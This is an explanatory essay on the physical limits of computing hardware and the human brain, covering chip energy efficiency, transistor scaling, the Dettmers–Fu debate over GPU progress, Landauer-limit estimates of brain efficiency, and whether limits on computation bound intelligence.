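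Ho and colleagues then ran a simulation that repeatedly picked random values from all these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, because the work of multiplication grows as the square of the number of digits. On that assumption, the limit was 207 times the H100's efficiency.

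How much of this headroom chips have used since 2023 depends on the number of bits. At 16 bits, Rubin is still about 170 times below the limit, so chips have used very little of it. For four-bit operations, which the estimate was about, Rubin is about 310 times below the limit. That is more than 207 because Rubin does only nine times as many four-bit operations as 16-bit ones, not 16 times as many, as Ho and colleagues assumed. The H100 had no four-bit circuits, so it had to run these operations at its eight-bit speed, which left it about 1,700 times below the limit. By this measure, chips have used a factor of five.

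If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a further 310-fold improvement would take 17 years, or 12 to 22 years given the uncertainty. But the estimate covers only short wires near the arithmetic circuits and leaves out fetching data from memory, so it is better understood as a limit on arithmetic than as a forecast for whole machines. Rubin's memory uses 770 watts, which comes to 2.2 × 10^-14 joules per four-bit operation at full speed. Even if everything else took no energy, that would keep a chip below 4.6 × 10^13 operations per joule, only three times what Rubin does now. To approach the limit, engineers would have to cut the memory energy per operation by a factor of a hundred or more, either by bringing memory closer or by using each number more times after fetching it.

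Ho and colleagues' limit also applies only to some designs, because they left out reversible chips, analogue chips, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory. The Landauer limit is much further away. If a four-bit operation erased 100 bits, the Landauer limit would allow 3.5 × 10^18 operations per joule, about 230,000 times Rubin's efficiency.

Chipmakers care about energy efficiency, but it isn't their main goal. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculated that running it for five years would use only about $3,000 of electricity. NVIDIA raised Rubin's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to get higher clock speeds and faster memory. If electricity becomes a larger share of the total cost, companies will have more reason to build slower, more efficient chips.

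### How small transistors can get

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when the limit on shrinking transistors will stop GPUs from getting faster. It fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of processor cores explain almost all the improvement in speed. It assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. At that size, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores became too simple to work well.

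In the model, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and core counts stop growing around 2033. GPU performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second for 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores. Rubin already reaches 1.3 × 10^14 by this measure, so the model leaves room for at most about an eightfold gain.

The weakest premise is that the length in a manufacturing process's name indicates the size of its transistors. Epoch AI relied on it because the two had shrunk together in the past. Rubin uses a "3-nanometre" process, but neighbouring transistor gates in such a process are about 48 nanometres apart, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected that this distance would fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If those projections are right, manufacturing difficulties will slow the shrinking long before transistors reach the size of an atom.

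The model also leaves out chips stacked on top of each other. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's next design, Feynman, will use stacking. Stacking shortens the wires and puts more transistors in the same area, but all the heat still has to leave through the same surface.

### Earlier forecasts

Engineers have predicted the end of chip improvements many times, usually for good physical reasons. In the early 2000s, the chip industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off, would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Leakage from 80 billion of the older flat transistors would total about 520 watts.

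The physics behind that forecast was correct for flat transistors, but the forecast failed because manufacturers changed the design. In a FinFET, which became common in the 2010s, the current flows through a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around it, which lets the gate shut the current off more completely. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion FinFETs would leak only about 0.01 watts.

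Clock speeds did stop rising, for a related reason. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. Reducing the dimensions and the voltage to 70% cuts the energy of a switch to 0.7³, or 34%, of its previous value. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and they can run 1.4 times as fast without producing more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

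Dennard scaling stopped working in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. At room temperature, changing the current through an ordinary transistor by a factor of ten takes at least 60 millivolts, so at very low voltages a transistor's on and off states are hard to tell apart. That minimum depends on the thermal energy, kT, so better manufacturing can't lower it. Supply voltages have stayed near 0.7 volts, and the H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, less than half the clock speed of the processor that Intel cancelled in 2004.

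A 2005 estimate cited by Ho and colleagues put the maximum for the technology of the time at about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin chip does about 14 billion, even though the company has been cutting back its 64-bit circuits. It is uncertain whether the estimate was wrong, because it had no stated uncertainty and Rubin's transistors are very different from those of 2005.

Forecasts about Moore's law are also hard to score. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* argued that the law had either stalled already or would soon reach fundamental limits, depending on the measure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Rubin has 336 billion transistors. That is over four times as many as the H100, or a doubling about every two years, which matches Moore's law. But Rubin is made of two pieces of silicon, each with only about twice as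 many transistors as the H100. Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors for a given price, and the launch price of the best GPUs rose 23% a year from 2007 to 2025, so progress by that definition has been slower than the transistor count suggests.

### Dettmers's argument and Fu's reply

The best-known recent forecast is *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which Dettmers published in December 2025. He argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less for moving data, so a chip can easily do arithmetic faster than its memory can supply the data. He thinks GPUs reached their best performance per cost in about 2018. He attributes the gains since then to features that engineers can add only once, including tensor cores, faster memory and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and argues that these are now used up. He expected improvements to whole racks and data centres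 to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers thinks this matters because each further improvement in AI needs exponentially more computing. Better chips used to offset that increase. Without them, the cost grows exponentially too, and he concluded there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later, and the company's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his reply. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and chips answering users' questions often use less than 10%. Fu expected better software and four-bit training to recover much of the unused capacity. He added that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so they didn't yet show what the newest chips could do.

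Fu's figures show useful but limited room for improvement in how fully chips are used. Going from 20% to full use would be a fivefold gain, equal to about five years of hardware improvement at 40% a year, but no system reaches full use. Some of the capacity is idle because the arithmetic circuits are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. Software can reduce the waiting by reusing data better, but it can't make the memory faster.

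Hardware has kept improving since the exchange. At eight bits, Rubin does about twice as many operations per joule as the B300 of the year before, so the gain didn't come from using fewer bits. Ibarra and colleagues compared unverified early tests of Rubin by the cloud company CoreWeave with their own tests of the previous generation, Blackwell. For the same power, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens as Blackwell at ordinary speeds and about four times as many at 200 tokens per second for each user. Rubin is more expensive to own and run, so the cost per token fell by less, about a third at ordinary speeds.

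But Dettmers was right about where the difficulty lies. Sixteen-bit efficiency has barely moved since 2022, and much of Rubin's advantage in these tests comes from faster memory, which he named as one of the few improvements left. Rubin can also store a model's parameters in about three bits each, but it then multiplies them as eight-bit numbers, at half its four-bit speed. Dettmers predicted that kind of trade-off between memory and arithmetic.

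Software has improved as Fu expected. NVIDIA's claim that Rubin produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell uses Blackwell running 2025 software as the baseline. Blackwell's gains since then explain much of the difference between that figure and the two to four times given above. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore did about 1.8 times as much of this work, although faster memory probably accounts for part of the gain.

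Scaling hasn't stopped either. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the electrical power these chips need must grow by about 80% a year. Spending is rising quickly too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This fits Dettmers's point about exponential costs. His forecast runs until the end of 2027 and could still come true, but the cause would more likely be a shortage of money or electricity than a physical limit on chips.

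Even if the hardware forecast proves right, it doesn't show that AGI (artificial general intelligence) is impossible. Dettmers would also have to show that AGI needs more computing than people can get from chips about as good as today's, and he gives no estimate of how much it needs. Much of his case has little to do with chip efficiency. He counts physical work as part of AGI, and argues that robots will have little impact because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect and factories already have specialised machines.

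Later models don't support Dettmers's other suggestion, that Google's Gemini model might mark a plateau in AI progress. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general capability index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and AI systems had produced the proof about fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues describe. Dettmers doesn't dispute that AI is useful. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate with Fu, he advised people to use AI agents or be left behind.

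## How close the human brain comes to the limits

Comparing the human brain with physical limits is another way to judge how much computing hardware could improve. If evolution has brought the brain close to a physical limit, a machine that matches a person on the same power will have little room for improvement, and further gains will take more energy or better software. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if the brain is a million times short of the limit, about two decades of hardware progress would remain after AI reached human level. An AI that could design its own hardware might make that progress much faster.

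### The brain's erasure budget

The brain releases its heat into the blood and skull around it, which are at about 310 kelvins. At that temperature the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain using 20 watts can erase at most

20/(2.97 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

This budget is generous, because it assumes that all the brain's energy goes into erasing bits. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites estimates that about 40% of the energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins and fats. Some of the rest carries signals from place to place. Corrections like these would probably lower the budget by a factor of two or three, which makes little difference here.

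Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform every task a brain can. The erasure budget gave one possible upper bound. An ordinary FLOP takes two n-bit numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least n bits. With 8-bit numbers, the budget would allow about 9 × 10^20 FLOP per second. The circuits that chips use for multiplication also erase intermediate results, about 8n² bits in an efficient design. That is 512 bits for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the bound to about 10^19 FLOP per second.

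The argument's weak point is that nobody knows whether the brain does anything like a FLOP. The Landauer limit caps how many bits the brain can erase, not how many FLOPs a computer would need to do the same job. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge by looking at an old one. If every brick takes a pound of mortar and the old bridge used 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but only if the old bridge was made of bricks. For the brain, the bound holds if a typical useful operation erases at least one bit and if one FLOP is enough to replace that operation. The first premise could fail in principle, because reversible computing performs operations without erasing bits.

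Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that the bound holds anyway, with orders of magnitude to spare. The physicist Jess Riedel noted that the senses have to discard information. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye from a flying rock, but the brain only needs to know which way to dodge. Another physicist, Jared Kaplan, expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation. Others were more cautious. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, noted that if evolution had found useful reversible operations early on, brains might have relied on them from the start, and Michael Frank thought that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible.

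The argument from heat is stronger than any of these. About 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses (the junctions between neurons) every second, so the brain uses about 2 × 10^-13 joules per signal, enough to erase 70 million bits. Some experts thought 1 to 100 FLOP would cover the learning that takes place when a signal crosses a synapse. Even if their estimates were a thousand times too low, the brain would need far fewer FLOPs per signal than the number of bits it has the energy to erase.

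Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation more directly, by adding up what neurons and synapses appear to do, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. All these figures are rough, as he says. If 10^15 is right, the brain uses enough energy for 7 million erasures each time it does the equivalent of one FLOP.

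### Cannell's case for a nearly optimal brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, reached a similar figure by a different route. In an essay of late 2021, he estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. He reasoned that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out through each stretch of its membrane before it can fire again. He took this as evidence that an AI could be far more efficient than a brain.

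Jacob Cannell disagreed, concluding in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size. He calculated the least energy that each part of the brain would need and compared the results with the roughly 10 watts he took the brain to use.

He began with reliability. If a bit has an energy of about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), close to the Landauer limit, thermal noise flips it almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it fails about one time in a hundred, and it becomes very reliable only at around 1 eV. On this view, a reliable bit takes about 50 times as much energy as the Landauer limit.

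Cannell then applied the same energy to wiring. He treated a wire as a row of elements, each about a nanometre long, that lose up to 1 eV each time they pass a bit along. Moving one bit one millimetre therefore takes about 10^-13 joules. He estimated that the brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibre. If each stretch carries 10 bits per second, the wiring needs about 1 watt. Less reliable signals might need only 0.1 watts.

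The synapses need a similar amount. In Cannell's model, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its own strength, as in an artificial neural network, but represents the numbers as amounts of electric charge. Each charged particle crosses at random, so a signal of N particles has noise of roughly √N and about √N distinguishable levels. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, which takes about 65,000 particles, and Cannell assumes 100,000. For 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, he estimates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt. He adds that when a signal arrives at a real synapse, about as many ions cross the membrane.

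The brain's slowness is also consistent with a limited power supply. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. Cannell calculates that a machine similar to the brain would use 10 kilowatts at a million cycles per second and 10 megawatts at a billion. With a fixed 10 watts, a designer therefore has to choose between a small, fast memory and a huge, slow one. Cannell argues that the huge, slow memory is better for an animal that has to learn from a lifetime of experience.

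That is a good explanation of why brains are slow, but it doesn't limit the speed of machines. The fast version uses a million times the power because it does a million times as much thinking, so the energy per thought stays the same. Ten megawatts is also about a hundredth of what the New Carlisle data centre can supply, although removing that much heat from something the size of a brain would be a separate problem.

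Cannell also qualifies his claim about the brain with the words "given its size". A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy, and he thinks the brain could be ten times smaller in radius, or at the very most a hundred. He allows that the brain may be a few orders of magnitude from the limit for a machine of any size. Evolution may have kept it larger partly because a smaller brain giving off the same heat would be much hotter.

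### DaemonicSigil's reply

DaemonicSigil (2023) gave the most direct answer in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepting that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but denying that a machine has to lose that energy. Cannell had relied on a formula by Frank that assumes the machine throws away all the energy of a bit, but Frank explains later in the same paper that the machine can recover part of it. The experiments on erasure support DaemonicSigil on this point.

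DaemonicSigil also saw no reason why multiplication has to use noisy amounts of charge. By his estimate, Cannell's method needs about 6,000 eV for an 8-bit multiplication, while a digital one could in principle need less than

2 × 8 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV

Even if noise turned out to be useful to the brain, it wouldn't raise the minimum energy needed for the brain's computation, because a machine can take in random bits from its surroundings and gain energy by doing so.

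The 0.32 eV covers only erasing the two inputs, so reaching it requires a circuit that is otherwise reversible. A multiplier that also erased 512 intermediate bits would need at least 9 eV, still hundreds of times less than Cannell's figure. But an ordinary digital multiplier for 8-bit numbers has about 3,000 transistors. If each switched once and lost 1 eV, the total would be 3,000 eV, half of what Cannell calculates for charge. Digital arithmetic therefore saves little energy by itself. Most of the saving comes from recovering the energy each time a transistor switches, which conventional chips don't do.

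On wiring, DaemonicSigil pointed out that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it stops. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell had dismissed superconductors as impractical and light as too bulky for short connections, because its wavelength is about a thousand times that of an electron. DaemonicSigil replied that these are engineering limits, which a future inventor might overcome.

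Even for ordinary wires, Cannell's figure doesn't look like a minimum. With the capacitance that Ho and colleagues give for wires on chips, charging one millimetre takes 10^-13 joules at 1 volt, which matches Cannell's estimate, probably by coincidence. At 0.1 volts it takes 10^-15 joules, a tenth of Cannell's estimate for that voltage. That is still about 240,000 kT, so thermal noise would hardly ever corrupt the signal. Wires use as much energy as they do mainly because transistors need a fairly high voltage to switch properly.

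### What Cannell conceded

In the comments under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell said he had always meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of their signals, and that brains belong to the same class. When another reader objected that he often left this out, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He thought this narrower claim was still enough to argue against an AI suddenly becoming vastly more efficient on ordinary hardware. He doubted reversible computers would ever be practical, and said hardly anyone was working on them.

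With that restriction, the brain's efficiency is no longer evidence of a physical limit on machines. It could still be evidence of a design-bound limit, but critics disputed that too. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one reader asked how a synapse could be anywhere near a limit when each signal involves releasing about 10,000 molecules, taking them back up, and pumping out the thousands of ions that cross the membrane. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it also stores a strength, multiplies by it, adjusts it as the brain learns and amplifies the signal. The reader replied that none of this explained why so many molecules were necessary.

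How close the brain comes to the limits depends on how much precision a synapse needs, because the number of particles grows as the square of the number of levels. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because neural networks seemed to need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well. But he also cites measurements of about 5 bits in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Five bits means 32 levels and about 1,000 particles instead of 65,000, which would lower the minimum energy for synapses by a factor of 64. Cannell argues that a minority of precise synapses accounts for most of the energy. This may be true, but his result is very sensitive to the number of bits per synapse, which is uncertain.

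The prize didn't settle whether the brain is near a limit. The organiser, who was impressed by Cannell's analysis but felt unable to judge it, offered $250 in April 2023 for a serious check of the technical claims, and a reader offered to match the sum. The money was to reward entries that moved the debate forward, whoever was right, so an award is little evidence for either side. The organiser thought DaemonicSigil's post was a step in the right direction but relied too much on exotic reversible machines. Gietelink Oldenziel announced the awards in July 2023 in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* and called Cannell's claims "radical".

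Another commenter thought the question mattered less than people assumed. An AI with the ability of one person could use a thousand times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts, and its electricity would still cost less per hour than the minimum wage. Cannell replied that all the energy the world produces, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would run only 250 million such machines. Both points are correct. The first human-level machines could be worth running without being as efficient as the brain, but efficiency would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted billions of them.

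### Measured energy per bit

Measurements of nerve cells put the brain much further from the Landauer limit. *Brain activity and cognition* describes work by Simon Laughlin and colleagues on the visual system of blowflies, which found that handling one bit takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the chemical fuel of cells. Each molecule supplies roughly 20 kT, so handling one bit takes about 290,000 times the Landauer limit. The same article also gives the energy as 5 × 10^-14 joules, which is about 60 times more than 10,000 molecules can supply and would be 17 million times the limit. The lower figure is close to Yudkowsky's half a million, although other nerve cells and kinds of signal may differ widely.

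William Levy and Victoria Calvert published an energy audit of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, in 2021. They counted the energy neurons use to combine their inputs as computation, and the energy they use to send signals to other neurons as communication. Computation took only about 0.1 watts and communication about 3.5 watts. They found that, even excluding communication, a neuron computes about 10^8 times less efficiently than physics allows.

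A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so 0.1 watts gives each one 6 × 10^-12 joules per second, enough to erase 2 billion bits at the theoretical minimum energy. A typical neuron fires about once a second or less. If its output carries as much as 10 bits per second, it uses about 2 × 10^8 times the minimum energy needed to erase that many bits.

Levy and Calvert's audit found that communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation, which supports Cannell on one important point. Their figure of 3.5 watts for communication in the cortex is about 4 to 35 times his estimate of 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's wiring. But their 0.1 watts for computation is at the bottom of the range he gives as a minimum for synapses. If both figures describe the same process, most of his range is too high to be a minimum.

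### The 79% estimate

Ma and Guo reached the opposite conclusion in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, published in June 2026. They report that the brain uses only 1.26 times the energy that the Landauer limit requires, which makes it up to 79% efficient. They estimate that today's best chips are about a ten-millionth of one percent efficient.

The figure comes from a model of the brain, not a measurement of erasure. Ma and Guo simulated small groups of neurons arranged on the surface of a sphere, which saves energy by keeping their connections short. A group could settle into different repeating patterns of activity, depending on how the neurons started. In one group of ten neurons, the pattern repeated every 288 milliseconds. Ma and Guo count each distinguishable pattern as a separate state in which the brain could store information.

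The number of patterns depends on the shortest interval the brain can distinguish. Ma and Guo assume that this is one Planck time, or 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, which physicists often regard as the shortest meaningful time. They also assume that small groups combine into larger ones across the whole brain, with each level adding more patterns, and calculate a maximum storage of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. This is several thousand times the highest earlier estimate they cite.

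The rest of the calculation appears in an earlier version of the paper, by Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They convert the storage into computing speed by assuming that the brain works through all of it every 50 milliseconds, and that each FLOP uses three 64-bit numbers. This gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Each FLOP then erases two 64-bit numbers, so the least power is

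6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × kT ln 2 = 2.37 watts

An older study of the brain's energy use suggests that computing and communication take about 3 watts, and 2.37 divided by 3 is 79%.

The Planck-time assumption alone makes the result impossible to accept. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system needs an average energy of at least 3 billion joules to reach a fully distinguishable state within one Planck time. A neuron's share of the brain's mass is equivalent to about 1.6 million joules, so a neuron would need about 2,000 times the energy of its entire mass to store information this way.

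Coarser timing lowers the information. A neuron's membrane responds over about 20 milliseconds, and picking out one moment in that period gives 138 bits if timing is precise to the Planck time, 34 bits at a picosecond and about 4 bits at a millisecond. The result depends even more on how groups of neurons combine. Ma and Guo also give a conservative estimate of 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, in which small groups are simply linked together. With that value, the same formula gives an efficiency of 0.09%, even with Planck-time precision.

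The formula also implies that the brain erases its whole memory about 13 times a second, which is hard to reconcile with how long memories last. Ma and Guo describe their limit as "merely a rough reference", but also say that its closeness to the brain's actual power use supports their model. That reasoning is weak, because different assumptions about timing could put the limit almost anywhere, including above the brain's actual power use. A favourable commentary by Wang in the same journal in October 2026 repeats the 79% figure without testing it.

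The result is very different if we count only the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister find in human behaviour. The brain then uses 2 joules per bit, or 7 × 10^20 times the Landauer limit. This is an equally poor measure of efficiency, because it ignores nearly everything the brain does to produce the behaviour.

### How much better than a brain a chip could be

Comparing the brain with chips avoids having to count bits in the brain, though it still depends on estimates of how much computing a brain does. If 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match a brain, the brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin chip does 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule with four-bit numbers, so on this estimate the brain is about three times as efficient as the best chips of 2026.

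Ho and colleagues put the limit for conventional chips at about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. This table compares that limit with the brain across the range Carlsmith finds plausible, counting one FLOP as one four-bit operation.

| FLOP per second needed to match a brain | Brain's equivalent FLOP per joule | Limit for conventional chips, as a multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 9,400 |
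| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 94 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 0.9 |

Cannell's claim about conventional computing is therefore correct if the brain's work takes 10^17 FLOP per second, and badly wrong if it takes 10^13. At the middle estimate, conventional chips could eventually become about a hundred times as efficient as a brain. That is much less than Yudkowsky's factor of half a million, but it still leaves a lot of room for improvement, and reversible machines could in principle go further.

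This comparison is too favourable to chips in one respect, because Ho and colleagues' limit excludes the energy used to fetch data from memory. The brain stores the strength of each connection at the synapse that uses it, while a chip has to fetch its parameters from elsewhere. Cannell calculates that reading 10^15 bits across 3 centimetres of a graphics processor would take about 3,000 joules. Doing this a hundred times a second, to keep up with one brain, would take 300 kilowatts. A thousand copies of the same mind could share each reading, which would reduce the power to 300 watts per copy, still 15 times the brain's total power use.

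## Whether a limit on computation is a limit on intelligence

Physics limits what a machine can compute, but that limits its intelligence only if better thinking requires more computing. The simplest argument for a ceiling on intelligence does not rely on that assumption. A machine with n bits of memory can start in at most 2^n states, and each starting state amounts to a program together with its data. For a given task, time limit and scoring method, every program has a score, or an average score if chance plays a part. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one has the highest score, and the machine cannot beat that score through self-improvement without more hardware.

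This argument proves that a maximum exists, as it would for a pocket calculator, but it doesn't show how high that maximum is. A chip with 250 gigabytes of memory has 2^(2 × 10^12) possible starting states, a number with about 600 billion digits. Nobody can search through them all, and the best one might be slightly or vastly better than today's programs.

Which program is best also depends on the task. The best program for one fixed exam contains the answers, and it would fail any other exam. A useful limit on intelligence would need a range of tasks, a rule for weighting them, and a way to convert operations into scores.

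### Thinking faster and thinking better

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of simulated people running on computers that keep getting faster. If the people and their surroundings speed up equally, nobody inside notices. The people have the same conversations and make the same mistakes, in the same order, as they would have without the speedup. Outsiders see a faster society, but its members are no more intelligent.

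Speeding up only the people gives them more time to think about each thing they observe, which should improve their decisions. But they also observe less for every hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that a limited amount of information limits what anyone can do. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises an objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a dog would never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thought.

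Speed and intelligence are hard to separate. A chess program with more time looks further ahead and plays better moves, and Hutter accepts that there is no clear boundary between the two. Extra computing improves decisions only if the program makes good use of it, and many learning methods stop improving far below the best possible result.

No accepted unit of intelligence exists that could settle how much computing is worth. Hutter cites a collection of more than 70 definitions, and Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, likewise found an abundance of attempts over the past century. Hutter prefers a definition that he developed with Shane Legg, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

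Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected performance in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore counts about a thousandth as much.

The highest score on this scale belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every program that could explain what it has observed. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so real machines can only approach its score. No general method exists for calculating K, so nobody can work out exactly how far below AIXI a person or a chip is.

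Even if the maximum were known, it would still be unclear how much the remaining distance to it matters. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose score I rises towards a maximum of 1. Changing the score to 1/(1 − I) keeps every player in the same order, but the new score rises towards infinity. He finds the first scale more natural, since 1 doesn't seem infinitely better than 0.999. But he adds that in a society of near-perfect competitors, a tiny advantage might decide who survives. He doubts that people are already close to the maximum, but says he can't rule it out.

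### Bits learned per joule

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi propose separate measures for how efficiently a system learns and how efficiently it controls things, instead of defining intelligence as a whole.

The learning measure is the number of new bits a system stores about its environment, divided by the energy it uses. Suppose a maze has 20 doors, each equally likely to be open or locked. A robot that starts out knowing nothing about the doors and learns the state of all 20 gains 20 bits. If it uses 2 joules, it scores 10 bits per joule.

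For a system that works in repeated cycles, the maximum score is 1/(kT ln 2), or 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat at room temperature. The Landauer limit applies because a finite memory eventually fills up, and the system must then clear old information to store anything new. The maximum holds only if the system reuses its memory and returns to a standard condition after each cycle, and if the score includes the energy needed to prepare blank memory. If that energy were not counted, a robot supplied with blank memory could copy the state of the doors into it reversibly, releasing arbitrarily little heat, and its score would have no upper limit.

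For control, the measure starts from "empowerment", the most information that a system's actions can carry into its later observations. A robot that can reliably move to any of eight distinguishable positions has an empowerment of log2 8, or 3 bits. Dividing empowerment by the expected energy of the actions gives bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest the same maximum for this measure, but only as a plausible benchmark.

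They also compare two language models from the Pythia family, which have 410 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. The larger model uses 2.98 bits to encode each token of a test, compared with 3.44 for the smaller one. Over a billion tokens, this saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so the saving was about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

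That figure measures something different from the Landauer figure, which appears to be 21 orders of magnitude higher. The choice of a billion tokens was arbitrary, and testing the same models on a trillion would give 100 bits per joule, although neither model would have learned more. Takahashi and Hayashi say they are not offering a universal score for intelligence. Their framework is useful for comparing two systems on the same test, but a bit learned about a maze counts the same as a bit learned about chemistry, regardless of what each lets the system do.

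### When good prediction wastes energy

A result from the University of Innsbruck suggests another problem with ranking minds by energy efficiency. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) studied an idealised agent that exchanges one symbol at a time with its surroundings. The agent receives an observation on a physical carrier, replaces it with an action, and sends the carrier back.

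The agent can gain energy from this exchange. Letting a bit of known value become random can turn up to kT ln 2 of heat into work, which is erasure in reverse. The agent therefore benefits from observations that it can predict and from actions that are random. Its average gain per round is at most

H(A|M) − H(S|M)

in units of kT ln 2. H(S|M) is how uncertain the next observation is to an agent with memory M, and H(A|M) is how uncertain its own action is, given the same memory.

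When an agent's actions don't affect later observations, it gains the most energy by predicting as well as its memory allows and forgetting what it did. These two aims can conflict when its actions do affect what it observes. In the simplest example, action 0 always leads to observation 0, while action 1 leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that remembers its action makes the best possible predictions, but it gains no energy because it has no uncertainty about that action. An agent with no memory that picks action 0 about 71% of the time gains the most energy, 0.27 kT ln 2 per round.

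The university's press release, idw's *The price of remembering* (2026), compares this to a robot that forgets how hard it pushed a door, even though remembering would help it predict how the door will move. Only ideal agents in some environments must forget to be as energy-efficient as possible, although the release's headline makes the claim about AI in general. The energy saved is also minute. At room temperature, the gain in the example is about 8 × 10^-22 joules per round, while a Rubin chip uses some 85 million times as much on a single four-bit operation.

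The proof matters more for how we measure intelligence, because in these environments the best predictor is not the most energy-efficient agent. Judging which is more intelligent requires deciding what the agents are for, which can't be derived from thermodynamics.

### Physical ceilings in a model of runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, put physical limits directly into an equation for an AI that improves itself. In simplified form, their ceiling on how fast its capability I can grow is

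growth rate ≤ Φ(I) × σ × P/(kT ln 2)

P is the power available for computing, so the last part is the number of bits the machine can erase per second. At room temperature, a gigawatt allows 3.5 × 10^29 bit erasures per second. The factor Φ(I) describes how much existing capability speeds up further improvement, and σ is the most capability the machine can gain for each bit it erases.

The physics in this equation is sound, at least for machines that erase bits as they compute, but only σ connects it to intelligence, and Landauer's principle doesn't give a value for σ. A better learning algorithm would gain more capability from the same number of erasures, so estimating the maximum value of σ requires knowing how good the best algorithm is, which is the original question.

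Limited power doesn't rule out runaway growth in this model either. Capability can't become infinite in a finite time if Φ grows at most in proportion to I, but it can if Φ grows as I², even at constant power. The outcome depends on whether each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier, which physics doesn't determine.

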